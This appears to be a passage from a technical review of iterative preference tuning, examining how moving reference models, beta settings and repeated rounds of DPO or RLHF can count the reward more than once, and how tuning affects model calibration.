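Better scores don't rule out double counting, because win rates can't penalize it. Suppose the judge shares the annotators' preferences and compares the model with an opponent that gives A and B equally often. Counting a tie as half a win, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 40%. A model that gives A 37% of the time then wins 47% of comparisons. If counting the reward twice raises A's share to 58%, the model wins 52%, and at 99.9% it wins 60%. The win rate is highest for a model that always gives the judge's favorite response, even if only a narrow majority prefers it.

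In these studies the judge's preferences are often very close to the annotators'. Much of the training used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs whose preferences come from GPT-4 scores, and GPT-4 models also judged the benchmarks. But models can improve even when the labeler and judge differ. Pan and colleagues' Instruct models learned from pairs that a different reward model had ranked, and Pythia learned from human choices. GPT-4 models still judged those results, and all these sources could favor thorough, well-organized answers.

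Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their Llama models on MixEval, whose questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics have known answers, so the scores don't depend on taste. The model scored 64.8 before preference tuning, 71.2 after DPO, and 71.1 or 71.3 after TR-DPO, depending on the version. The moving reference, which added 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, added almost nothing here. The extra gain on AlpacaEval 2 seems to come from qualities that judges like and MixEval doesn't measure, such as style or level of detail.

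### Whether the original beta was too large

A moving reference weakens the penalty, so it should help whenever the penalty was too strong. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the penalty was often too strong in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with the original model as a fixed reference, and varied beta.

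| Beta | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

Two well-known projects had used a beta of 0.1, which is five to ten times the best value here. A developer who started at 0.1 could count the reward several times and still be moving toward the best setting. But the margin for error is small, since halving the best beta lowered Mistral's score by almost 4 points and left Tulu worse than before tuning.

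At beta = 0.005, Mistral gave the preferred response the higher probability in 70% of held-out pairs, up from 61% at beta = 0.01, but its text was judged worse. Liu and colleagues link the decline to extreme changes in the probabilities of a small set of tokens. The probability of the end-of-response token fell the most, and outputs grew longer.

An overly strong penalty explains Pre-DPO's results less well. Pan and colleagues searched seven values of beta from 0.005 to 1 for ordinary DPO, so they had already tried weaker penalties for their fixed-reference models. For two of the four models, the best value was 0.005, the lowest they tried, so an even lower value might have done better. But for those two models, the larger second beta adds too little to the target to have the same effect as a much lower first beta.

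### Whether a moving reference trains better

The strongest evidence that a moving reference improves training comes from comparing models at equal distances from the original. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia at several values of beta and measured each model's KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 then rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the original model, the methods did about equally well. Further away, DPO's ratings fell earlier, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. They conclude that lowering beta in DPO is not enough to match TR-DPO.

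This difference could not exist if every run reached its exact optimum with the same reward. Every policy would then be a tilt of the original model, and a stronger tilt always moves a policy further from that model, so two policies at the same distance would be identical. Since their ratings differed, some runs must not have reached the exact tilt, and the training path affected the result. In one matched pair, with beta at 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO, TR-DPO's model gave higher probability than DPO's to both chosen and rejected responses, and less of its probability had moved to texts outside the dataset.

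*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a possible reason. It argues that the penalty built into DPO and related methods works only while the policy stays close to its reference. Updating the reference frequently keeps the two close.

Yuan and colleagues give a different account, which they call premature satisfaction. When the reference favors the rejected response, DPO sharply reduces the pair's weight in the gradient before the policy has come to prefer the chosen response. Suppose beta is 1, the reference's log-odds for the chosen response are −3, and the policy's are −1. The weight has already fallen to 0.12, although the policy still prefers the rejected response. Even a reference that had gone through preference tuning favored the rejected response in about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback.

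Whether that is a failure depends on what the reference is for. In the running example, a single correct update leaves A at 37%, so the policy still prefers B. On the Bayesian reading, the prior is meant to have this effect. Yuan and colleagues would want training to continue. Their remedy treats the reference as neutral wherever it favors the rejected response, which at beta = 1 would take A to about 63%. This changes the target of training. They concede that the remedy may amplify errors when the label is wrong and the reference correctly favored the rejected response.

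### Comparing at the same effective temperature

A fair test would compare the repeated procedure with one round from the original model at the same effective beta. For two runs at beta = 0.05, the control is a single run at 0.025 with a fixed reference, the same pairs and the same total training. If the repeated procedure does better across several random seeds, it is the better training method. A tie would mean that repetition is just a more laborious way to lower beta. Because runs stop short of their targets, researchers should also measure how far the log-odds moved.

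Pan and colleagues did not try 0.025 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the model whose target doubled. Liu and colleagues unintentionally ran an experiment close to the control. In an appendix, they used their best Mistral model, tuned at beta = 0.01, as the reference and trained the original model again on the same data. The effective temperatures below follow from adding the values of 1/beta.

| Procedure | Effective temperature | AlpacaEval 2 |
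|---|---|---|
| One run at 0.01 | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| One run at 0.005 | 0.005 | 12.36 |
| 0.01, then 10 | 0.00999 | 15.20 |
| 0.01, then 1 | 0.0099 | 16.75 |
| 0.01, then 0.1 | 0.0091 | 14.99 |
| 0.01, then 0.01 | 0.005 | 15.07 |
| 0.01, then 0.005 | 0.0033 | 14.80 |

Two runs at a beta of 0.01 have the same target as one run at 0.005 but scored 2.7 points higher. This suggests that a moving reference trains better, or at least that it stops at a safer distance. But the two runs still scored lower than a single run at 0.01. The best repeated procedure used a second beta of 1, which adds only 1% to the tilt, so almost none of its small gain can come from counting the reward again.

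These are single scores without error bars. The runs with a second beta of 10 and of 1 have nearly the same target, but their scores differ by 1.55 points, so the 2.7-point advantage is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their loss on held-out pairs, so the two procedures may have stopped at different fractions of the full tilt.

None of these comparisons measured calibration, which excess weight on the preference data should worsen. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) did compare calibration for fixed and moving references, using a modified version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain pairs. The moving reference shifted 0.5% of the way toward the policy at each step. Calibration error was slightly lower with the moving reference (0.087 versus 0.094 on grade-school mathematics, and 0.096 versus 0.102 on factual questions), whereas double counting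 predicts that it would be higher. However, the paper did not match the effective temperature. It also computed calibration error from the confidence of separate verifiers and judges, so the error could fall even while the tuned model's own probabilities became too extreme.

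## Collecting new preferences in every round

Developers who run several rounds often collect new comparisons in each round so that annotators judge the latest model's outputs. No comparison then counts twice, but if the new annotators have the same tastes as the old ones, K rounds with a moving reference still count the reward K times. Whether this overcounts the evidence depends on what the new comparisons are evidence of.

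### What a second batch should change

In the running example, the original model gives A a probability of 20%. Suppose that seven of the first ten annotators pick A, so one round at beta = 1 raises it to 37%. Ten new annotators then compare the same responses, and six of them pick A. Over both batches, 13 of 20 people prefer A, or 65%, down from 70% in the first batch. Tilting the original model once by this pooled estimate gives A 32%, so the second batch should lower A's probability. With a moving reference, the second round raises it to 47%, because it adds another tilt toward A based on the 60% share instead of using that share to correct the earlier estimate of 70%.

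New comparisons of this kind are evidence about the reward. Each round should therefore update the reward estimate, using the previous round's posterior over rewards as the prior, and then derive the policy from the latest estimate. Using the tuned policy as the next prior would be correct if the responses were competing hypotheses and each annotator supplied independent evidence about which one is true.

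Suppose A and B are answers to a factual question, exactly one is right, and each annotator independently picks the right one 70% of the time. A vote for A multiplies the odds that A is right by 7/3, and a vote for B divides them by 7/3. If seven annotators vote for A and three for B, the net four votes raise the probability that A is right from 20% to 88%. More votes with the same split should bring that probability closer to 100%. The table compares the procedures when every batch has ten new annotators who split seven to three.

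| Procedure | A's probability after one batch | After five batches |
|---|---|---|
| One tilt of the original model by the pooled reward | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One round per batch with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.945 |
| Bayes' rule for which answer is right | 0.88 | above 0.9999 |

For the factual question, the moving reference is more cautious than the evidence warrants. For a question of taste, it gives the majority too much weight, because the 30% who prefer B are not making a mistake that more votes could expose. Even for facts, the calculation holds only if annotators err independently. If most of them share a misconception, new annotators will repeat it.

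A developer might also want responses that would satisfy several people. In the earlier example about inoffensiveness, one round tripled the probability of the safer response relative to the other. Five rounds would multiply this ratio by 243, which is the correct factor for targeting responses that five independent readers would all find inoffensive. That target is legitimate whether or not the annotators are new, and the developer could aim for it with the first batch's reward by setting beta to 0.2.

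Adding up the rounds is also right when each batch concerns a different quality. If the first annotators judge clarity and the second judge politeness, a policy meant to be both clear and polite needs both tilts. But real batches usually overlap. Suppose every round's reward combines a preference shared by all annotators, such as a liking for thorough answers, with one specific to that round. At beta = 1, training for K rounds with a moving reference counts the shared preference K times and each specific preference once.

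### Where the labels come from

"New data" can mean new judgements by people, new responses scored by an existing reward model, or responses and judgements that both come from the model being trained. The table sorts the common designs by what they add.

| Design | New in each round | New evidence about people | Effect of K rounds with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons | Responses and judgements | Yes | Shared preferences count K times, each comparison once |
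| Frozen reward model | Responses | None | The learned reward counts K times, errors included |
| Model as its own judge | Responses and judgements | None | The model's own leanings count repeatedly and can grow |
| Human comparisons pooled over rounds | The latest batch | Yes | The reward counts K times, and the first batch enters every round |

A frozen reward model can't supply new evidence about annotators, however many responses it scores. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information in it. Extra rounds still helped in their experiments. They trained one reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and used it to relabel a set of response pairs. Ordinary DPO trained on these pairs directly,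 while iterative DPO first fitted a second reward model to them and then used that model to label new responses over three rounds. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, iterative DPO won more comparisons against the starting model than ordinary DPO did.

They attribute much of the gap to the separate reward model, which recovered the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did. A frozen reward model can therefore make better use of old evidence. We can't tell from win rates whether extra weight on the reward also contributed.

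The usual way of labeling adds weight even within one round. Like Pan and colleagues, developers who use iterative DPO pair the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest-scoring. If the reward model estimates that 70% of people prefer A to B, the labels still record A as the winner every time the two are paired, a preference of 100 to 0. The DPO loss then has no finite minimum for that pair. Zhang and colleagues propose training on the estimated probabilities as well as the original labels, which keeps more of the 70 to 30 split. Their method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

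*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows this compounding in an experiment with image generators, where a model is trained repeatedly on a selection of its own outputs. The images are new in every round but are selected using the same preferences, and airplanes, the most preferred class, make up a growing share of the output. Adding real images to the training data moves the output back toward the real distribution.

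Self-rewarding language models need neither a separate reward model nor new annotators. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes the prompts and candidate responses, then is prompted to judge those responses. This can bring out knowledge that the model's ordinary responses don't reflect, since recognizing a good answer may be easier than writing one. But the judgements depend on what the model already contains, so agreement between this round's judge and the last round's is not independent confirmation.

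The worst case is a judge that prefers whatever it is most likely to write. If its log-odds for A over B equal the policy's, a round at beta = 1 doubles the policy's log-odds. In the running example, A would fall from 20% to 6% after one round and 0.4% after two, although most people prefer it. Real judges are better, but any part of their judgement that follows their writing habits will grow in the same way.

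Pooling human comparisons across rounds with a moving reference uses the older comparisons repeatedly, even though it looks like the safest design because each reward model learns from everything collected so far. Suppose four batches are the same size and a pooled reward is roughly the average of its batches. The first batch determines the whole reward in round one, half in round two, a third in round three and a quarter in round four. Its weights add up to 2.08, compared with 1.08 for the second batch, 0.58 for the third and 0.25 for the last. Together the weights total four, equivalent to four copies of the reward, and more than half of that total comes from the first batch.

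This unequal weighting also adds noise. If each batch's estimate of a reward gap has a standard error of 0.7, the total shift in log-odds has a standard error of about 1.7 under pooling, compared with 1.4 if each round uses only its latest batch. Pooling makes the last reward model more accurate, but it also makes the final policy noisier unless the developer returns to the original reference.

### Letting the model choose what people judge

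In most of these designs, the current policy produces the responses that annotators compare. Old preferences therefore influence the new dataset, which may look like a way of counting them again. It is not, as long as the judgements themselves are new. The probability of the whole dataset is a product, over all comparisons, of

P(this pair, given earlier data) × P(this judgement, given the pair and the reward).

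The first factor is the probability that the policy offers the pair. It depends on the earlier data but not on the unknown reward, so it cancels when we use Bayes' rule to compare possible rewards. Similarly, a doctor who chooses a second test because of the first result can combine both results without counting the first one twice.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) use this likelihood in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They fit the reward to all comparisons collected so far, without correcting for which model generated the responses. In their theoretical version, a second policy generates responses whose rewards are uncertain, to make the next comparisons more informative. They prove that the main policy's average shortfall from the optimum shrinks toward zero as rounds accumulate, under standard assumptions and with the original model as the reference.

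The argument fails if the developer discards comparisons because of how annotators judged them. For example, keeping only pairs on which everyone agreed would make preferences look stronger than they are. The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. If it can't, the best fit depends on which responses people judge, and the policy's influence over that selection becomes a separate problem.

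Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study this problem. Suppose the reward model gives a flattering answer a score of 8 when annotators would give it 5. Producing that answer earns a high reward now, but it also puts the answer into the next training set, where annotators' judgements should lower its score. A policy trained with the next reward model in mind would discount the 8 in advance. Gauthier and colleagues derive the discount. In simplified form, with squared error as the reward model's loss, it is

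−(learned reward − true reward) × (sensitivity of the score)²,

where the sensitivity measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Ordinary training in rounds ignores this term. Their analysis describes a loop in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. They call the outcome alignment collapse.

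In a ten-dimensional simulation with a known true reward, ordinary training approached the best point and then drifted away, while training with the extra term converged on that point. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward.

The language-model test used a model with one billion parameters, with another model standing in for annotators. Over 500 steps, the model generated eight responses to each prompt and was trained to imitate the best one. A separate judge then compared the corrected versions with ordinary training on 817 questions. The version that computed the correction from the stand-in annotator's preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 242, lost 201 and tied the rest. These results are good evidence that the correction helps, but weaker evidence that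 ordinary training had collapsed.

The derivation holds whether the reference is fixed or moving, so alignment collapse is a different failure from the repeated tilt. Collapse can occur when the reward is counted only once, and a moving reference would cause the reward to be counted K times even if the reward model had no errors.

### Restarting each round from the original model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on collecting new preferences over several rounds. It uses AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, provided the preference labels in place of human annotators. Because this model defined the true reward, the researchers could measure over-optimization directly.

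Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each, they collected new judgements on the current policy's responses, trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it. They varied which comparisons they trained the reward model on, how they combined reward models from different rounds, and which policy each round started from.

Over-optimization decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true reward, but improvement began to level off after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from every round gave higher true rewards than using only the latest batch or a sample from every batch, particularly when the policy's KL divergence from the original model was between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the true reward became negative after a single round but stayed positive in every multi-round version tested with a restart. Averaging the reward models or combining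 their scores made little difference, although some combinations improved when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

The choice of starting policy had a larger effect. Restarting from the original model in every round was most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round began each new round further from the original model and often failed to recover if they had already over-optimized. They over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues link this to the loss of variety during prolonged training. Starting partway between the latest policy and the original model gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

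Pooling the comparisons and restarting is the best combination, and the statistical argument also supports it. Four reward models are trained on the first batch of comparisons, but restarting discards the policies that the first three produced, so the reward and each comparison count only once in the final policy. The earlier policies affect the final one only through the responses they generated for annotators to judge.

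A moving reference can make early mistakes hard to undo. Suppose an early reward model wrongly shifts the log-odds between A and B by 5 in favor of B, and a later reward model correctly puts the gap at 0.85 in favor of A. Each further round at beta = 1 moves the policy back by only 0.85, so it takes about six rounds to undo the mistake, whereas a restart removes it at once.

The experiment can't establish that the reference was responsible, though. Restarting changes both where training starts and which model the policy is penalized for leaving. An over-optimized policy may recover poorly because it no longer produces the responses it would need to learn from. A run that started from the latest policy but kept the original model as its reference would separate the two effects. The study also measured true reward, not calibration.

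### The opposite result in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues found that a moving reference did better. They trained models to solve mathematics problems in several turns, writing Python code and reading its output before answering. Their version of DPO leaves the code's output out of the loss because the policy doesn't write it. They split 60,000 training problems into three sets, one for each round, and generated 30 solutions per problem. A program checked the final answers, and each preference pair had one right and one wrong solution.

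The table gives the percentage of problems that Google's Gemma 1.1 7B solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and in MATH, a harder set. The number of copies is the number of rounds divided by beta for a moving reference, and 1/beta for a fixed one.

| Procedure | Beta | Copies of the reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | 0 | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| One round | 0.1 | 10 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
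| Three rounds, fixed reference | 0.1 | 10 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Three rounds, moving reference | 0.5 | 6 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Three rounds, moving reference | 0.1 | 30 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three rounds, moving reference | 0.01 | 300 | 81.7 | 50.1 |

At beta = 0.1, accuracy was 4.0 percentage points higher on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH with the moving reference than with the fixed one. Xiong and colleagues point out that using a moving reference in effect maximizes the reward alone. They suspect that this is safe in mathematics because the reward is more accurate than in general chat, and because only a small share of possible responses are correct, so variety matters less.

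The other rows suggest that extra weight on the reward is not the whole explanation. Three rounds at beta = 0.5 with a moving reference put less total weight on the reward than the fixed-reference run at 0.1, yet they scored higher. The fixed-reference run also ended below the result of a single round with the same reference and beta, although repeating a round with the same target should at worst leave the policy where it was. The fixed-reference run probably had a training problem, such as new pairs providing little training signal once the policy had moved far from its reference.

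The number of copies also doesn't change the model that training approaches here. A right solution beats a wrong one in every pair, so the labels imply infinite log-odds. With unlimited training, a fixed and a moving reference would both approach the original model restricted to right answers, as in Dymetman's analysis. Beta and the number of rounds affect how quickly a real run approaches that limit. With annotators' graded rewards, the fixed and moving references would lead to different models.

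Repetition also carries different risks for correctness labels than for judgements of taste. A model that learns to give the wrong answer less often does not misrepresent a minority of readers, because a wrong answer is not a legitimate preference. The labels can still be misleading. Xiong and colleagues noticed that models sometimes memorized an answer and gave it after faulty reasoning, and they filtered out some of these cases. Repeated rounds reinforce any such solutions that pass the check, along with the good ones.

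Even here, the model's samples became less diverse as the share of correct solutions among them rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. Drawing a third of the samples from the previous round's model helped. Without those samples, scores fell from 83.9 to 83.1 on GSM8K and from 51.2 to 49.5 on MATH. With beta at 0.01, the model improved most in the first round, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in later rounds to the same loss of diversity.

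When the researchers allowed more than 16 attempts per problem, the models solved about as many problems before preference tuning as after it. Tuning had raised the probability of solutions the model could already find, but had added few new ones. This is consistent with a tilt, which can only redistribute the original model's probability. Xiong and colleagues also note that a stronger penalty helps preserve abilities outside the training task. Scores on two mathematics tests would not show whether the moving reference weakened those abilities.

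### New pairs and an already tuned reference

A developer who can't afford new annotators can divide an existing dataset and use a different part in each round. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this in *sDPO* (2024) with a 10.7-billion-parameter model. They trained it first on about 12,000 pairs from one source and then on about 60,000 from another, using the model from the first stage as the reference for the second. The final model averaged 74.31 on four benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for DPO on all the pairs at once.

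Splitting the pairs at random eliminated the gain. That version still moved the reference between stages, but it scored 72.56, slightly less than ordinary DPO. The successful split had put the easier source first, the one where the starting model's rankings already matched more of the labels. The order or grouping of the data therefore seems to have mattered more than the moving reference. More than two thirds of the successful split's gain over ordinary DPO came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

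Kim and colleagues also measured how much of the second dataset's preferences a reference already contained. They computed the log-odds that each model gave the chosen response over the rejected one, averaged over the second dataset:

| Model | Training so far | Average log-odds for the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No preference pairs | −38.6 |
| After stage one | First dataset | −25.1 |
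| After stage two | Both datasets | 84.4 |

Stage one raised the average by 13.5 although the model had not seen any of these pairs. The two datasets evidently had preferences in common, and the new reference already included some of them when stage two began. Because of this overlap, training on fresh pairs counts a shared preference again. The average doesn't show which preferences were shared, and differences in response length can have a large effect on such figures.

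The rise of 109 in stage two is much larger, and Kim and colleagues take it as a likely sign of overfitting. They warn that a developer who adopts a public model as a reference may not know which pairs it was already trained on. The developer could then reuse those pairs by accident, believing they are new.

Errors can pass from one round to the next in the same way. *TPMM-DPO* tests this by randomly reversing a chosen fraction of the labels in three rounds of iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, a frozen reward model labels newly generated responses. The previous policy serves as the reference. The table gives the tuned model's win rate against the starting model, in percent.

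| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The last two rows behave as repeated tilting predicts. With half the labels reversed, the data favor neither response on average, and the policy barely improves or worsens. With 70% reversed, the data favor the worse response, and each round moves the policy further in the wrong direction. Collecting new responses does not prevent this, because their labels contain the same error.

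The middle rows need another explanation. With 10% of the labels reversed, the data still favor the better response nine to one. Exact rounds would continue to improve the model, yet it got worse in the third. The reward model that supplied the labels also gave the third model's responses a lower average score than the second's, 0.589 against 0.621, so over-optimizing for that reward model's scores doesn't explain the decline. Random errors in a limited dataset or in training are more plausible causes. *TPMM-DPO* attributes the decline to noise that accumulates through the reference, and a reference averaged from several rounds' policies did avoid it. A run with new pairs and the original model as a fixed reference would test that explanation more directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

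### Practice in published pipelines

Published methods differ in which model they use as the reference in each new round. *TPMM-DPO* describes the previous round's policy as the standard choice for iterative DPO. Xiong and colleagues recommend that choice for mathematics, but they cite two earlier projects on general chatbots that kept the original model as the reference and still improved from round to round. They also say that penalizing divergence from the original model is widely adopted in practice.

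*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, beginning with Llama 3.1. For each generation, the team gathered recent conversations, had trained annotators compare responses, and trained reward models. It then produced a new chat model with supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning.

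The annotators' questions changed over time, as the team added features such as image generation and tried to correct particular failures. These changes added new parts to the reward, which were appropriate to add to what earlier generations had learned. Other preferences, including a general liking for engaging replies, probably persisted through all 15 generations. These count once if every generation uses the same Llama model as its reference, but could count up to 15 times if each generation uses the previous chat model. The count is lower if training stops short of the target.

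Nie and colleagues filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not learn to rely on such features. This limits the damage in either case. A small bias toward long replies would do little harm in one round, but every new batch of preferences would repeat it.

They describe the process as climbing a landscape whose height is user engagement, with steps large enough to make progress and small enough to avoid overfitting. For that purpose, the reward is meant to accumulate. Seven of the eight models they tested after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on their measure of engagement depth. These tests show that users responded to the changes, but not whether the models still reflect how divided the annotators were.

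## Overconfidence after preference tuning: measurements and causes

A single round of preference tuning is often enough to make a model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and usually comes before preference tuning, can have the same effect. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a sign that a developer has counted preference evidence twice. The predicted effects of double counting are more specific and concern how confidence changes from one round to the next.

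OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) drew attention to the problem with plots showing that the model was well calibrated before tuning on human feedback and clearly less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a single temperature adjustment largely repaired a tuned model's calibration. Temperature scaling divides all of a finished model's log-probabilities by one number and renormalizes, so a number above 1 makes every distribution flatter. This temperature is distinct from the beta of the KL penalty.

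Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. The newer measurements come from researchers who test models with public weights.

### Confidence at each stage of training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested models from successive stages of training on 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. They measured assigned probability as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that long answers would not automatically score low. They focused mainly on confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

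The clearest comparison uses Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a version from every training stage. In the table, the first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4% |
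| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, largely because the tuned models were confident more often, including when they were right. The last column adjusts for this, and the share of wrong answers still roughly triples. That share had already doubled after supervised fine-tuning, before the model had seen any preference pairs, and one round of DPO raised it further. Programs checked the answers in the last stage, so the final increase can't come from applying the annotators' reward again.

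An error share above 5% in the last column doesn't prove overconfidence, because a geometric mean of 0.95 over three tokens corresponds to a probability of only 0.86 for the whole answer. Comparing the stages with each other is fairer, since answers averaged about three tokens at every stage. The first token's entropy, which doesn't depend on answer length, also fell at each stage, from 3.63 to 2.82, 2.15 and 1.94.

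The paper also compares five base models with the chat versions their developers released. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat versions, and for Llama 3.1 8B the ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. The exact figures are unreliable because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the main table, tuning lowers the Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 46%, but the breakdown by dataset implies a rise from about 39% to 51%. Both tables show a large increase in confident errors, from 38 to 596 in one and from 23 to 672 in the other.

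Some of the increase comes from the format of the prompt. Chat models normally receive questions inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Mistral 7B made 1,630 confident errors with the template and 864 on bare questions, compared with 63 for the base model. Llama 3 8B made 637 with the template and 108 on bare questions, compared with 18 for its base model. By these counts, changes in the weights explain about half of the increase for Mistral and only 15% for Llama, although *The Alignment Paradox* concludes that they explain most of the effect.

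In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also separated the effects of tuning and the chat template, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured the probability that each of six models gave to each answer's letter. Tuning raised the ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points without the chat template, and the template added 2.7 more. The increases varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 without the template and 0.109 with it, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.062 to 0.384 without it and 0.421 with it. The template may matter less here because a multiple-choice question already dictates the form of the answer. Neither set of comparisons between base and chat models can separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the supervised fine-tuning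 before it.

Measuring confidence by agreement among samples gives similar results. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, but tuned models were not reliably so. In *The Alignment Paradox*, researchers drew ten more samples for each confident error, and the tuned models kept giving the same wrong answer in 68% of cases, so sampling again often fails to expose the mistake.

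### Supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

The stages of Tülu 3 differ in both data and training method. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) held the data constant. They trained separate copies of Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a policy-gradient method. Each run used the same 35,000 training examples and 1,600 steps.

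The tests covered seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

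| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". But both methods lowered the ECE relative to the starting model, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and the model's confidence, already near 100%. The experiment is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration, but it only weakly supports the claim that DPO damages it.

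This seems to contradict the Tülu results, where supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse. The training data probably explains the difference. Xie and colleagues trained on correct answers to the same kinds of questions they tested, so the model could learn how often each kind of answer is right. Tülu's supervised data was a general mixture of 940,000 examples.

After GRPO, the model was underconfident about many trivia answers and overconfident about others, because training had pushed its odds of "Yes" toward both extremes. The researchers sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the fifth group from the bottom, the model's average confidence was 1%, but 44% of the answers were right. In the seventh, its average confidence was 100%, but 79% were right.

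The DPO run also used a tuned model as the reference for another round, and calibration error fell. This is consistent with the idea of double counting, because the new pairs set right answers against wrong ones and so supplied new evidence about the questions on the test. Using a posterior as the next prior is correct when the evidence is new.

### Why base models are calibrated and tuned models need not be

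Base models learn by predicting text, and their training loss is the negative log-probability of what comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this loss rewards calibration. Suppose that on a group of questions a model can't tell apart, it gives one answer 70% and the only alternative 30%, but the first answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence in the first answer to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, the minimum. If the model can easily learn such an adjustment, training should already have made it.

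A reward for right answers creates a different incentive. On the same questions, a model that gives the better answer with probability p earns an average reward of

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct 60% of the time, and a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model earns 0.52 on average if it gives the likelier answer 60% of the time, and 0.60 if it always gives it. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is therefore to always give that answer, although it is wrong 40% of the time. A model can become overconfident in this way without counting any evidence twice, because the objective rewards the best answer and ignores how well the model's probabilities match the facts.

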